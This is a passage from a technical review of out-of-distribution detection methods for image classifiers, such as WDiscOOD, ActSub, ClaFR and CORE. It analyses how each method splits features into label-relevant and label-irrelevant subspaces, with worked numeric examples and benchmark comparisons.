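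Whitening also makes the discriminants orthogonal, which affects what remains in the label-irrelevant part. For example, two features might each have a within-class variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, with two classes whose means differ by (1, 0). Without whitening, the discriminant is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}(1,0)^\top$, which points along (1, −0.9). The class means still differ by 0.67 along the perpendicular direction, (0.9, 1), so the supposedly label-irrelevant part keeps two thirds of the distance between them. After whitening, the discriminant points along the difference between the means, and its orthogonal complement contains none of that difference.

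### WDiscOOD step by step

In *WDiscOOD*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) built an OOD detector on whitened LDA. They estimate the class means and scatter matrices from 200,000 ImageNet training images, 200 per class, and whiten the features with the within-class covariance. They then keep the $N_D$ discriminants with the largest Fisher ratios. These span the label-predictive part, which they call the whitened discriminative subspace. Its orthogonal complement is the label-irrelevant part, which they call the whitened discriminative residual subspace.

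Let the columns of Q be an orthonormal basis for the chosen discriminants, and let μ_c and μ₀ be the class means and the overall mean of the whitened features. For a new image, the two distances are

$$r_{\text{pred}}=\min_c\lVert QQ^\top(x-\mu_c)\rVert,\qquad r_{\text{irr}}=\lVert (I-QQ^\top)(x-\mu_0)\rVert$$

The first is the distance to the nearest class centre in the label-predictive part. The second is the distance to the centre of all the training data in the label-irrelevant part, where the classes should overlap. The score is a weighted sum:

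$$S=-(r_{\text{pred}}+\alpha\, r_{\text{irr}})$$

For a ResNet-50, Chen and colleagues use 1,000 discriminants and α = 5. For a ViT-B/16, they use 500 discriminants and α = 1.

The method needs labelled ID images but no logits, so it also works on encoders without a classification layer, where the energy score and ViM cannot be computed.

### At most C − 1 discriminants

scikit-learn's *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* notes that C class means span at most C − 1 dimensions. LDA can therefore find at most C − 1 directions with a Fisher ratio above zero, however many features there are.

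ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the limit is 999 feature directions. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) lists how many directions remain for several networks.

| Network | Features | Directions left over |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 768 | 0 |
| Swin-B | 1,024 | 25 |
| MobileNetV3-L | 1,280 | 281 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 1,049 |

On a ResNet-50, the class means agree exactly in at least 1,049 directions, which provides a natural place to split the features. The setting of 1,000 discriminants is one more than the limit of 999, so the last one has a ratio of zero.

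The ViT has no natural cut-off because its class means can differ in all 768 directions. Keeping 500 discriminants leaves out the 268 directions with the smallest Fisher ratios, but these ratios can add up. If each were 0.1, the class means would typically lie about √26.8 ≈ 5.2 within-class standard deviations from the overall centre in those directions. Measuring every image from that centre would then make some classes look more unusual than others.

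The limit of 999 discriminants also helps to explain an experiment in which Chen and colleagues varied the number of discriminants on the ResNet-50 from 10 to 2,000. Each part detected OOD inputs better as the number rose, until the improvement levelled off. With only ten discriminants, up to 989 directions that distinguish the classes remain in the label-irrelevant part. Beyond 999, none remain there, and any further discriminants are arbitrary. For the combined score, they report the best result from eight values of α at each setting, so that curve shows how well the method can perform with a well-chosen weight.

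Chen and colleagues also compare the Fisher ratios in the two parts. In their poster, they report lower ratios in the orthogonal complement and take this as evidence that the method separates the two kinds of information. With 1,000 discriminants, however, the ratio in the complement has to be zero on the images used to fit them, even if other class information remains there. The lower ratios therefore don't show that the complement is independent of the label.

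### How the score differs from plain Mahalanobis distance

On the ResNet-50, all the class means coincide in the label-irrelevant part, so the plain squared Mahalanobis distance is again $r_{\text{pred}}^2+r_{\text{irr}}^2$. WDiscOOD uses the same two numbers, but adds a weighted $r_{\text{irr}}$ to $r_{\text{pred}}$ instead of adding their squares.

The weight α accounts for most of the difference. If the features were Gaussian, a distance over d whitened dimensions would average about √d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 regardless of d. A typical ID image would then have distances of about 31.6 over 1,000 dimensions and 32.4 over the other 1,048. Near these values, the sum of squares and the plain sum (α = 1) both respond almost equally to a change in either distance. Setting α to 5 makes the label-irrelevant part count about five times as much.

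Suppose one OOD image has a distance of 33.6 in the label-predictive part, which is 2 units more than usual, and a usual distance of 32.4 in the label-irrelevant part. Another has a usual distance of 31.6 in the label-predictive part and 33.4 in the label-irrelevant part, which is 1 unit more than usual. The plain distance is 46.7 for the first image and 46.0 for the second, so the first looks more unusual. The WDiscOOD sums are 195.6 and 198.6, so the second looks more unusual under that score.

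In the 128-dimensional example, by contrast, giving the label-irrelevant part less weight raised the average AUROC. That example mixed the two kinds of shift evenly, and the best weight depends on the mixture. The preference for α = 5 suggests that the OOD sets used with this ResNet-50 differ from ImageNet mostly in directions that don't separate its classes.

On the ViT, the identity above fails because the class means can still differ in the label-irrelevant part. WDiscOOD uses one centre for all classes in that part, so what it measures there also changes.

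### A distance to a centre instead of a residual length

ViM also removes a subspace from the features and scores the residual by its length. Chen and colleagues argue that this score assumes ID features have little left outside the subspace, whereas in their own method they expect the label-irrelevant part to contain plenty of information shared by all the classes.

The mathematical difference between ViM and WDiscOOD is smaller than it seems, because a residual length is also a distance to a centre, the method's origin. ViM computes its origin from the classifier's weights and biases, while WDiscOOD uses the mean of the training features. WDiscOOD also whitens the features, so it measures each direction in units of its usual spread.

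Whitening can make an unusual residual much easier to detect. Suppose the residual has two directions, with standard deviations of 5 and 0.1. An ID image might have a residual of (5, 0), with length 5. A shift of 1 in the second direction is ten standard deviations, but it raises the length only to 5.10. After whitening, the same shift raises the length from 1 to about 10.

In Chen and colleagues' tests, the label-irrelevant distance alone reached an average AUROC of 86.56% on the ResNet-50, compared with 84.01% for ViM's residual length. On the ViT, the figures were 93.72% and 92.44%. Both methods remove 1,000 directions from the ResNet-50's features, so the size of the residual can't explain the gap on that network. But the methods differ in the subspace, the centre and the scaling, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from using class labels to choose the subspace.

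Scaling alone may account for some of the gain. In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs its input, on features of medical images and scored the reconstruction errors. Without class labels, their average AUROC over five tests was 81.56% using the length of the error and 86.01% using a Mahalanobis distance. However, the length of a plain PCA residual already reached 85.03%, so the large gain from scaling may be partly specific to autoencoder errors.

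### What the whitening ablation shows

Chen and colleagues tested whether whitening has to come before LDA by running the method with and without whitening, each time using either Euclidean or Mahalanobis distance inside the two parts. Each cell gives FPR95 and AUROC in percent, averaged over six OOD sets.

| Whitening before LDA | Distance in each part | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Euclidean | 74.56 / 81.17 | 32.21 / 93.52 |
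| No | Mahalanobis | 53.65 / 86.20 | 29.81 / 93.47 |
| Yes | Euclidean | 49.86 / 87.23 | 26.49 / 94.41 |
| Yes | Mahalanobis | 49.85 / 87.23 | 26.60 / 94.40 |

The last two rows are almost identical, as expected. Whitening has already given the features unit variance within classes, so there is nothing left for a second correction to change.

With Euclidean distance, whitening raises the ResNet-50's AUROC from 81.17% to 87.23%. Chen and colleagues conclude that whitening helps to isolate class information from the rest. They call the improvement from using Mahalanobis distance after LDA slight, which is fair for the ViT but not for the ResNet-50. Changing only the distance raises the ResNet-50's AUROC to 86.20%, about 5 of the 6 points gained with whitening. Most of that gain therefore comes from measuring distances in suitable units, and at most about one point comes from a cleaner split.

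That last point could be due to the class differences that unwhitened LDA leaves in the complement, as in the example with correlated features. It could also be due to correlations between the two parts. Separate Mahalanobis distances don't account for these correlations, while whitening removes them.

When some features hardly vary, whitening magnifies these unused directions and so adds noise to the distance, as *ReMaD* (2026) notes. *ReMaD* avoids this by keeping only the directions with the largest variance. Ghojogh and colleagues describe a milder remedy, which replaces the smallest eigenvalues of the within-class scatter with their average. Chen and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to the scatter when they solve for the discriminants, but the features are already white by then, so this only rescales the eigenvalues. It doesn't change the directions or protect the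 distances from noise.

### Results on ImageNet

Chen and colleagues used ImageNet as the ID set and averaged their results over Textures, SUN, Places, iNaturalist, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O. Besides the two classifiers, they tested two ResNet-50 encoders, SupCon and CLIP. SupCon learns to give images of the same class similar features, and CLIP learns to match images with their captions. Each cell of the table shows their 2023 figures for FPR95 and AUROC, in percent.

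| Network | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | WDiscOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.20 / 86.64 | 69.47 / 81.53 | 49.85 / 87.23 |
| ViT-B/16 | 27.22 / 94.27 | 34.19 / 92.72 | 26.38 / 94.44 |
| SupCon | 46.95 / 89.78 | 42.51 / 90.35 | 40.10 / 90.89 |
| CLIP | 78.00 / 75.31 | 82.59 / 67.22 | 77.57 / 75.74 |

WDiscOOD has the best average in every row, but its lead over plain Mahalanobis distance is small. AUROC rises by 0.59 points on the ResNet-50, 0.17 on the ViT, 1.11 on SupCon and 0.43 on CLIP. In the whitening ablation, WDiscOOD scored 94.41% on the ViT, which would reduce that gain to 0.14 points. FPR95 improves more, by 3.35 points on the ResNet-50 and 6.85 on SupCon.

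The ResNet-50's gain comes almost entirely from two sets of scene photographs. AUROC rises from 84.31% to 86.74% on SUN and from 81.45% to 83.13% on Places. It changes by less than one percentage point on each of the other four sets and falls on two of those.

A gain this small could depend on how α was chosen. Lee and Kang studied a similar constant that balances the nearest-class distance against the variance of the class distances. On eleven ImageNet networks, choosing it on images from the same OOD set used for testing raised average AUROC by 0.52 points compared with choosing it on other OOD sets. Choosing it on a designated validation set did not inflate AUROC this way. WDiscOOD uses one α for all six OOD sets, which leaves less room for this effect, but its entire gain on the ResNet-50 is also about 0.52 points.

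The comparison with logit scores also needs caution, because WDiscOOD's lead of 37 points over the energy score reflects an unusual set of logits and wouldn't carry over to every ResNet-50. The energy score averaged only 49.84% on this ResNet-50, no better than guessing. Chen and colleagues' code loads its weights from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Lee and Kang tested two public versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in their training recipe, and the energy score's AUROC on Textures was 86.72% for one and 48.57% for the other. Chen and colleagues report 48.60%, so they probably used the second version.

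### Classes that differ in spread

LDA compares only the class means, so it misses differences in spread, as the linear adversary in the learned split does. In the earlier example, where two classes have the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 3, the Fisher ratio is zero, so LDA puts that direction in the label-irrelevant part.

The shared covariance also hides some anomalies. The average within-class variance in this example is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, so whitening divides every offset by √5 ≈ 2.24. An OOD image that resembles the narrow class but lies 3 units from its mean is three of that class's standard deviations away. After whitening, the distance is only 1.34, which looks normal.

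This matters in practice because ImageNet classes differ in covariance, as Linderman and colleagues found. Ghojogh and colleagues note that LDA assumes a single Gaussian cluster per class, so it also struggles when a class consists of several separate groups.

Quadratic discriminant analysis, a variant of LDA, gives each class its own covariance matrix. A covariance matrix estimated from n images has a rank of at most n − 1. Chen and colleagues sample 200 images per class, so each class's matrix would have a rank of at most 199 in a 2,048-dimensional space and could not be inverted. Each class would also need its own whitening map, so the classes would no longer share one set of discriminants.

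*Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) avoids the rank problem by giving each class its own 16-dimensional subspace and estimating a mean and covariance there. It scores a new image by its Mahalanobis distance within the subspace of its predicted class. This captures differences in spread that LDA misses, but the score excludes everything outside those 16 dimensions, so it can't detect an image that is unusual only there.

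## Can the split be read from the classifier's own weights?

PCA and LDA both estimate the two parts of z from training features. The split can instead be based on the weight matrix W, because W determines which changes in z affect the logits. This approach needs no covariance matrix, and one such method needs no training images.

### Directions that change no logit

The null space of W is the set of all vectors q with Wq = 0. Adding any of them to z leaves every logit the same. Take a classifier with three features and two classes:

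$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The features (4, 2, 3) give logits of 4 + 3 = 7 and 2 + 3 = 5. The direction (1, 1, −1) lies in the null space because adding it changes each logit by 1 − 1 = 0. Adding it twice gives the features (6, 4, 1), whose logits are still 7 and 5.

The vectors at right angles to the null space form the row space, which contains all linear combinations of the rows of W. Both feature vectors have the same row-space part, (3, 1, 4). They differ only in the null-space part, which is (1, 1, −1) for the first and (3, 3, −3) for the second. Because the null-space part doesn't affect the logits, no score computed from the logits alone can distinguish the two vectors.

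The rows of W span at most C dimensions, so with d features the null space has at least d − C dimensions. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, that is 2,048 − 1,000 = 1,048. A ViT-B/16 has only 768 features for the same 1,000 classes, so unless W is rank-deficient, its rows span the whole feature space and the null space contains only the zero vector.

### Unused is not the same as uninformative

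The null space can contain class information that the classifier doesn't need, so it isn't necessarily the label-irrelevant part. In the earlier LDA example with two correlated features, if the classes are Gaussian and equally common, the best possible classifier uses only the direction (1, −0.9) and labels about 87% of inputs correctly. A rule based only on the perpendicular direction, (0.9, 1), still labels about 60% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

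This split meets only one of the two label-information conditions for a perfect split. The used direction u contains all the information z has about the label, so I(u; y) = I(z; y), and the unused direction v adds none once u is known. But v alone still contains some information about the label, so I(v; y) is above zero.

Full neural collapse would remove the difference between being unused by the classifier and being uninformative about the label, because class means couldn't differ in the null space of the classifier's weights and features wouldn't vary within a class. Collapse is only partial in real networks, so each property needs separate evidence.

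### Null space analysis

An early use of this idea came from Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*. They measure the share of a layer's input that lies in the row space of its weights:

$$\text{NuSA}=\frac{\lVert Pz\rVert}{\lVert z\rVert},\qquad P=W^\top(WW^\top)^{-1}W$$

P projects onto the row space. In the example above, the ratio is 0.95 for (4, 2, 3) and 0.70 for (6, 4, 1), so the ratio separates two inputs that the logits can't. Cook and colleagues also add the ratio, summed over all fully connected layers, to the training loss so that training controls it.

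NuSA was tested on a small network with 64 inputs and one hidden layer of 32 units, trained on features from a Wide ResNet. Some CIFAR-10 classes served as known and the rest as outliers. Classification accuracy was nearly the same with and without the extra loss term. With five known classes, results were averaged over all 252 ways of choosing them. NuSA beat several dedicated outlier detectors but lost to nearest neighbours, local outlier factor (which compares local densities) and a detector based on angles between points.

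The test was easier than a real OOD task because the Wide ResNet had been trained on all ten classes, including those later used as outliers. Its features had therefore already been trained to separate the "unknown" classes from the known ones.

The description of the method is also inconsistent. The loss term pushes training data into the null space, which lowers their ratio, but at test time the algorithm flags inputs with a low ratio as outliers. It would therefore flag the inputs that most resemble the training data. Cook and colleagues presumably used one consistent direction in their experiments, but it is unclear from the text which one.

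### Shrinking the null space instead

*FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2025) treats the null space as a defect to repair, because an OOD input that differs from an ID input only in the null space gets exactly the same energy score. The method adds a linear layer that reduces the number of features before the classifier, which gives the last layer a smaller null space. It also adds a penalty that discourages W from having directions with very little effect on the logits.

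When applied to detectors that train on synthetic outliers, the method lowered FPR95 from 33.66% to 28.22% on CIFAR-10, from 50.96% to 42.77% on CIFAR-100, and from 39.33% to 36.50% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

The extra layer can't remove the blind spot, though. If it multiplies the original features z by a matrix A, the logits become WAz. The combined matrix WA still has rank at most C, so at least d − C directions of the original features still have no effect on the logits. Any benefit from the extra layer must therefore come from how it changes training.

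### Ranking directions by their influence

The null space is an all-or-nothing criterion, and it leaves nothing to score on a ViT. Zöngur, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replace it with a ranking. Their method, ActSub, starts from the singular value decomposition of the weights:

$$W=U\Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of V are orthogonal directions in feature space. Moving z by one unit along one of them changes the logit vector by a length of σ, that direction's singular value. Directions in the null space have σ = 0. ActSub puts the k directions with the largest singular values in what Zöngur and colleagues call the decisive component, and the rest in the insignificant component. "High-influence part" and "low-influence part" are more literal names, without implying how much class information each part contains.

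One feature direction p outside the null space also has no effect on the softmax probabilities, because it raises all the logits equally. When W has at least as many features as classes, p can usually be computed as W⁺**1**, where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W and **1** is a vector of ones. On a ResNet-50, adding this direction to the null space brings the number of directions that don't affect the probabilities to 1,049, the same number that LDA leaves over.

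Singular value decomposition ignores softmax, so it needn't give this direction a small singular value. In the three-feature example, p points along (1, 1, 2), and adding that vector raises both logits by 3. This direction has a singular value of √3, while (1, −1, 0), which alone determines the class, has a singular value of 1. A cut at k = 1 would therefore keep p's direction, which doesn't affect the class, and drop (1, −1, 0).

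Trained networks seem to avoid this problem. Zöngur and colleagues found that on many networks p lines up almost perfectly with the direction that has the smallest non-zero singular value. They suggest that training leads W to ignore p because the loss doesn't depend on it. The gradient of cross-entropy supports this. For a training image with label y, the gradient for row c of W is

$$(p_c-\mathbf 1[c=y])\,z$$

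where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class c. These factors add up to zero over the classes, so cross-entropy never changes the sum of the rows. Weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks all weights a little at each step, gradually reduces that sum towards zero. A small sum means that few changes in z can raise all the logits together, which gives p a small singular value. Subtracting the average row from every row of W would make the sum exactly zero without changing any class probability, and p would join the null space.

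FEVER-OOD uses a penalty that raises the smallest singular value. If that value belongs to p, the penalty makes the energy score more sensitive to a direction that doesn't affect the predicted class.

### Choosing the cut and scoring each part

ActSub chooses k by projecting the training features onto both parts and making the average lengths of the two projections as equal as possible. By Pythagoras, each part then holds roughly half of the squared length of a typical feature vector. The rule avoids a search over k, but it is not directly connected to class information. Features that are long in the null space for any reason will move the cut towards directions with less influence.

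For the low-influence part, ActSub compares a new image with a random tenth of the training set. It finds the N training images whose low-influence parts point in the most similar directions and averages their cosine similarities:

$$S_{\text{low}}=-\log\Bigl(1-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(z_{\text{low}},z_{\text{low}}^{(i)})\Bigr)$$

The logarithm stretches differences near 1, so average similarities of 0.90 and 0.99 become 2.3 and 4.6. The method is essentially a nearest-neighbour score on the low-influence part, because the squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity.

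For the high-influence part, ActSub uses activation shaping, a family of methods that alter individual features before computing the energy score. ReAct, for example, clips them. ActSub uses SCALE by default, which multiplies the features by a factor that depends on how much of their total comes from the largest ones.

Shaping depends on individual feature values, so the null space can influence it. If we clip at 5, the features (4, 2, 3) don't change and their logits stay at 7 and 5. But (6, 4, 1) becomes (5, 4, 1), with logits of 6 and 5, even though the two inputs had the same logits before clipping. Projecting onto the row space first turns both into (3, 1, 4), which clipping doesn't change. Zöngur and colleagues use "interference" to mean the effect of the low-influence part on shaping, and they remove that part before they shape the features.

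The final score is $S_{\text{low}}^{\lambda}\cdot S_{\text{high}}$, with λ chosen on validation data. Its logarithm is a weighted sum, so the balance between the two parts again depends on one number.

### What ActSub gains on near- and far-OOD inputs

The table shows AUROC in percent on the ImageNet test sets of OpenOOD, using a ResNet-50.

| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 75.89 | 89.47 |
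| SCALE on all features | 81.36 | 96.53 |
| SCALE on the high-influence part | 84.90 | 93.58 |
| Cosine similarity on the low-influence part | 67.51 | 92.74 |
| ActSub | 84.24 | 96.96 |

On near-OOD inputs, ActSub gains 2.88 points over ordinary SCALE and lowers FPR95 from 59.76% to 52.60%. On far-OOD inputs, it gains 0.43 points and lowers FPR95 from 16.53% to 14.29%.

The near-OOD gain comes entirely from the high-influence part. Removing the low-influence part before shaping raises near-OOD AUROC by 3.54 points, and adding the cosine score then lowers it slightly. On far-OOD inputs, the same removal lowers AUROC by almost 3 points, and adding the cosine score more than reverses that loss. So some of what Zöngur and colleagues call interference helped SCALE detect far-OOD images.

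The near-OOD gain depends on the shaping method. It is 4.43 points with ASH, which keeps only the largest features and rescales them, but 0.32 points with ReAct.

On another common group of ImageNet tests (iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures), ActSub raised average AUROC from 95.71% with SCALE to 96.74% and lowered FPR95 from 20.05% to 15.14%. The difference between the parts is clearest on Textures, where the high-influence part scored only 89.09%, the low-influence part 98.33% and the combination 97.66%. CoRP, a method based on a non-linear version of PCA, reached 98.14% on Textures in Zöngur and colleagues' own comparison, although they claim state-of-the-art results on all four sets.

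The low-influence part was much weaker on a MobileNetV2, a smaller network with 1,280 features. Its average AUROC was 76.20%, compared with 89.90% on the ResNet-50, although it reached 96.42% on Textures. The high-influence part scored 95.00% alone and 95.37% with the low-influence part added. On a DenseNet-101, ActSub improved on SCALE by 0.71 points with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and by 0.91 with CIFAR-100.

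### Which directions produce the gain

Zöngur and colleagues also kept the two scores fixed and tried three alternative splits: using PCA with 512 components, moving the softmax-invariant direction p from the PCA components into the residual, and using the null space and row space of W. Each cell gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC in percent.

| Split | Cosine on the low-influence part or residual | SCALE on the other part | Both |
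|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 64.10 / 71.55 | 80.97 / 96.10 | 80.40 / 96.17 |
| PCA, with p in the residual | 65.68 / 90.62 | 81.37 / 96.36 | 80.69 / 96.73 |
| Null space | 66.43 / 92.20 | 81.68 / 96.35 | 80.04 / 96.78 |
| Singular values (ActSub) | 67.51 / 92.74 | 84.90 / 93.58 | 84.24 / 96.96 |

The explanation based on interference applies most directly to the null space, where a change alters the features but not the logits. Yet removing only the null space raises SCALE's near-OOD result from 81.36% to 81.68%. ActSub gains the other 3.2 points by also removing directions with small, non-zero singular values, which do affect the logits. Most of the near-OOD gain therefore comes from changing the logits so that they depend only on the strongest directions of W, not from making the shaping step more consistent.

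The exact boundary matters little for the cosine score. On far-OOD inputs, using the null space alone gives results within 0.54 points of using ActSub's larger low-influence part.

Another test varied only which features were used to compute the cosine score. On far-OOD inputs, the score reached 76.34% with the high-influence part, 87.77% with the whole vector and 92.74% with the low-influence part. On near-OOD inputs, the whole vector did best, with 71.75%. When the cosine score was combined with the high-influence score, using the whole vector instead of the low-influence part lowered the result by 0.96 points on far-OOD inputs and only 0.13 on near-OOD inputs. Separating the features therefore helps the cosine score mainly when the OOD images are very different from the training data.

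### Low influence is not low variance

PCA would not find the same low-influence part, because the features can vary a lot in directions that W ignores. Zöngur and colleagues showed this on the ResNet-50 by comparing p with the singular vectors of W and with the principal components of the training features. The singular vector with the smallest non-zero singular value matched p almost perfectly. In the principal components, p was spread over many high-variance directions and overlapped most with the first.

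So the direction in which these features vary most is closely related to one that doesn't affect the class probabilities. This makes sense because cross-entropy doesn't penalize variation along p. It is also a case where PCA's ranking of directions by variance is misleading.

Moving the single direction p into the PCA residual raised the cosine score's far-OOD AUROC from 71.55% to 90.62%. But p can't be essential, because the null space doesn't contain it and still reached 92.20%. Adding p may help because cosine similarity ignores length. If all residuals share a large component along p, then the longer the rest of the residual is, the further the whole vector turns away from p, so the cosine also reflects length. D-KNN adds the mean back to each part, with a similar effect. The null space may already contain a large shared component, because features that are never negative have a mean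 far from zero.

This comparison covers only one direction on one network. That is enough to disprove a general rule that low influence means low variance, but not to show that most low-influence directions vary strongly. Most of them can vary little in a network close to neural collapse, such as Peng and colleagues' Wide ResNet, where a few principal components held nearly all the variance.

### Are the ignored directions random features?

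Zöngur and colleagues explain the success of the low-influence part by comparing it to the features of a random, untrained network. Such features can support many tasks because no particular task has shaped them. They argue that the loss doesn't depend on null-space directions, so the network keeps its initial random behaviour in those directions.

The first step of the argument is correct. For one image, the gradient of the loss with respect to z is $W^\top(\hat p-e_y)$, where $\hat p$ holds the predicted probabilities and $e_y$ is 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. This is a combination of the rows of W, so it has no component in the null space.

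Suppose the last feature layer computes z = Ah, where h comes from the earlier layers. If W stays fixed, each gradient step changes A only in the row space of W. Without weight decay, the part of A that produces the null-space component would therefore keep its random starting values. But the earlier layers train too, so the null-space component becomes a random projection of learned features, which is quite different from the output of an untrained network.

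Real training departs from the argument in two more ways. W changes throughout training, so a direction in its final null space may have affected the logits earlier. A ResNet-50 also sets negative values to zero after its last feature weights, which can carry changes from the row space into the null space.

A random projection onto many dimensions roughly preserves distances, so if the images of each class lie close together in h, they should also lie close together in the null-space component. The ignored directions would then contain plenty of class information, but in a form the classifier doesn't use. The main paper includes no comparison with an untrained network. Repeating the cosine score on an untrained network's features would test this claim, and training a new classifier on the low-influence part would measure how much class information remains there.

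### ClaFR needs no training data

A split based on W can also work when the training images are private. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed a method called ClaFR that uses only the weights and the new image's features. It applies the same decomposition to W and keeps enough directions to cover about 90% of the sum of the singular values. If $V_m$ contains those m directions, the score is

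$$S_{\text{ClaFR}}=\frac{\lVert V_m^\top z\rVert}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between z and the high-influence subspace. It has the same form as the ratios in NuSA and NECO, but NuSA uses the whole row space and NECO uses principal components. Wang, Lu and colleagues print the final score without dividing by the length of z, although their pseudocode computes the scaled feature first. The division is needed for the projection length to rank inputs in the same order as the reconstruction error that their method starts from.

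ClaFR was tested on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a contrastive loss, which draws images of the same class together. It averaged an AUROC of 89.32% over five OOD sets, against 86.99% for NECO, the next best method. Its FPR95 was 41.82%, compared with 48.76% for the best of the other methods. On a MobileNetV2 with publicly released weights, ClaFR's lead in AUROC was only 0.78 points. Cut-offs from about 80% to 95% all worked well on the ResNet-50.

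The ResNet-50 results aren't comparable with ActSub's because the training losses differ. The MobileNetV2 results allow a rough comparison on iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, where ClaFR averages 87.4% and ActSub 95.37%. The energy score's results differ by about 3 points between the two experiments, much less than the 8-point gap between ClaFR and ActSub. Doing without training data therefore seems to reduce performance substantially.

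ClaFR doesn't measure where z points within the subspace, so an input halfway between two classes can score as highly as a typical member of either. Wang, Lu and colleagues tested it only on convolutional networks, so they haven't shown that it works on transformers. On a ViT-B/16, the rows of W span all 768 dimensions, so the full row space would give every input a ratio of 1, and the score would depend entirely on which directions the 90% rule excludes. Computing the score requires no training images, but setting a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs requires some ID images.

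### CORE uses one class's weights at a time

ActSub and ClaFR use the same subspace for every image. Yang and colleagues' method, CORE, instead lets the split depend on the predicted class.

1. Find the predicted class ŷ and its row of weights, $w_{\hat y}$.
2. Project z onto that single direction to get $z_\parallel$. The rest is the residual, $z_\perp=z-z_\parallel$.
3. Before testing, average the residuals of the training images in each class c and scale the result to length one. This gives a typical residual direction, $\mu_\perp^{(c)}$.
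4. For a new image, compute the cosine between $z_\perp$ and the typical direction of its predicted class. Yang and colleagues call this the membership score.
5. Compute the energy score from the logits.
6. Standardise both scores, using their means and standard deviations on training images, and add them.

For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, CORE stores one direction of 2,048 numbers for each of the 1,000 classes, about 8 MB in total. It doesn't need a covariance matrix or a nearest-neighbour search.

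The table gives AUROC in percent for each network, averaged over eight OOD sets. MDS++ is Mahalanobis distance on features scaled to length one, as Müller and Hein recommend. ComboOOD adds a Mahalanobis distance to a nearest-neighbour distance.

| ID set and network | Energy | MDS++ | ComboOOD | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.3 | 81.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet 40-2 | 77.2 | 80.9 | 85.1 | 80.8 |
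| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 82.0 | 82.5 | 76.7 | 86.7 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 79.3 | 84.1 | 71.2 | 84.3 |
| ImageNet, Swin-B | 84.0 | 89.3 | 81.7 | 90.7 |
| Average | 80.6 | 83.6 | 80.5 | 84.9 |

CORE has the highest overall average, 1.3 points above MDS++, but its advantage varies. On CIFAR-100, it trails ComboOOD by more than 4 points on both networks. Yang and colleagues rank CORE first on all three ImageNet networks, although its lead is clear only on the Swin-B, where ViM comes second with 89.6%. On the ViT, CORE leads MDS++ by 0.2 points. On the ResNet-50, CORE and SCALE both average 86.7%, and the results for the eight sets put them only about 0.01 points apart. CORE stands out for its consistency, since it never falls far behind on any of these networks.

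CORE also needs little data. The main ImageNet results use about 1% of the training set, or 13 images per class, and using all the images raised CORE's AUROC by at most 0.8 points. Some competing methods do much worse with the small sample. On the ViT, the nearest-neighbour score rose from 44.8% to 77.8% with the full training set. But MDS++ and ViM were nearly as stable as CORE, changing by at most 1.4 and 0.8 points respectively. With all the training images, CORE still averages 87.9% over the three ImageNet networks, compared with 86.3% for MDS++.

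### CORE's residual still affects the logits

Yang and colleagues describe the residual as everything the classifier discards. That would be true if the classifier computed only the predicted class's logit. But the residual is at right angles to only one row of W, and the other rows can still respond to it:

$$\ell_c=w_c^\top z_\parallel+w_c^\top z_\perp$$

The second term is zero for the predicted class but generally not for the others. In the three-feature example, the input (4, 2, 3) has logits of 7 and 5, so the classifier predicts the first class. Projecting onto that class's weights, (1, 0, 1), gives $z_\parallel$ = (3.5, 0, 3.5) and $z_\perp$ = (0.5, 2, −0.5). The residual $z_\perp$ adds 1.5 to the second logit. Without it, the logits would be 7 and 3.5, and the probability of the first class would be 97% instead of 88%.

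Yang and colleagues acknowledge some of this "cross-talk" and argue that neural collapse limits it. Collapse does shrink the residuals of ID images, but the way it arranges the weights increases the cross-talk. With 1,000 classes, the cosine between any two collapsed rows is −1/999, so the rows are almost at right angles and $z_\parallel$ contributes almost nothing to the other 999 logits. Nearly all the variation in those logits comes from the residual. An OOD image with a large residual can therefore have quite different logits from an ID image with the same $z_\parallel$.

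This leakage does little harm to the combined score. The energy score is usually close to the largest logit, which depends only on $z_\parallel$, and CORE averaged 84.8% overall when the largest logit replaced energy. The leakage is mainly a problem for interpreting the residual, not for using it.

### CORE's residual is not label-irrelevant

The residual also contains class information by construction. Anyone who knows W can recover the predicted class from $z_\perp$ by taking its dot product with each row of W. Barring coincidences, only the predicted class gives zero. In the example, the dot products are 0 and 1.5, so the predicted class is the first. The residual therefore carries at least as much information about the label as the prediction does.

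This argument exploits the fact that CORE removes a different direction for each class, but the typical residual directions probably also carry class information. If we project each training image onto the weights of its own class, the average residual is

$$\mu_c-\frac{\mu_c^\top w_c}{\lVert w_c\rVert^2}\,w_c$$

which is the class mean with one direction removed. The membership score is therefore close to the cosine between an image and the mean of its predicted class. With 2,048 features, removing one direction leaves plenty of room for class means to differ.

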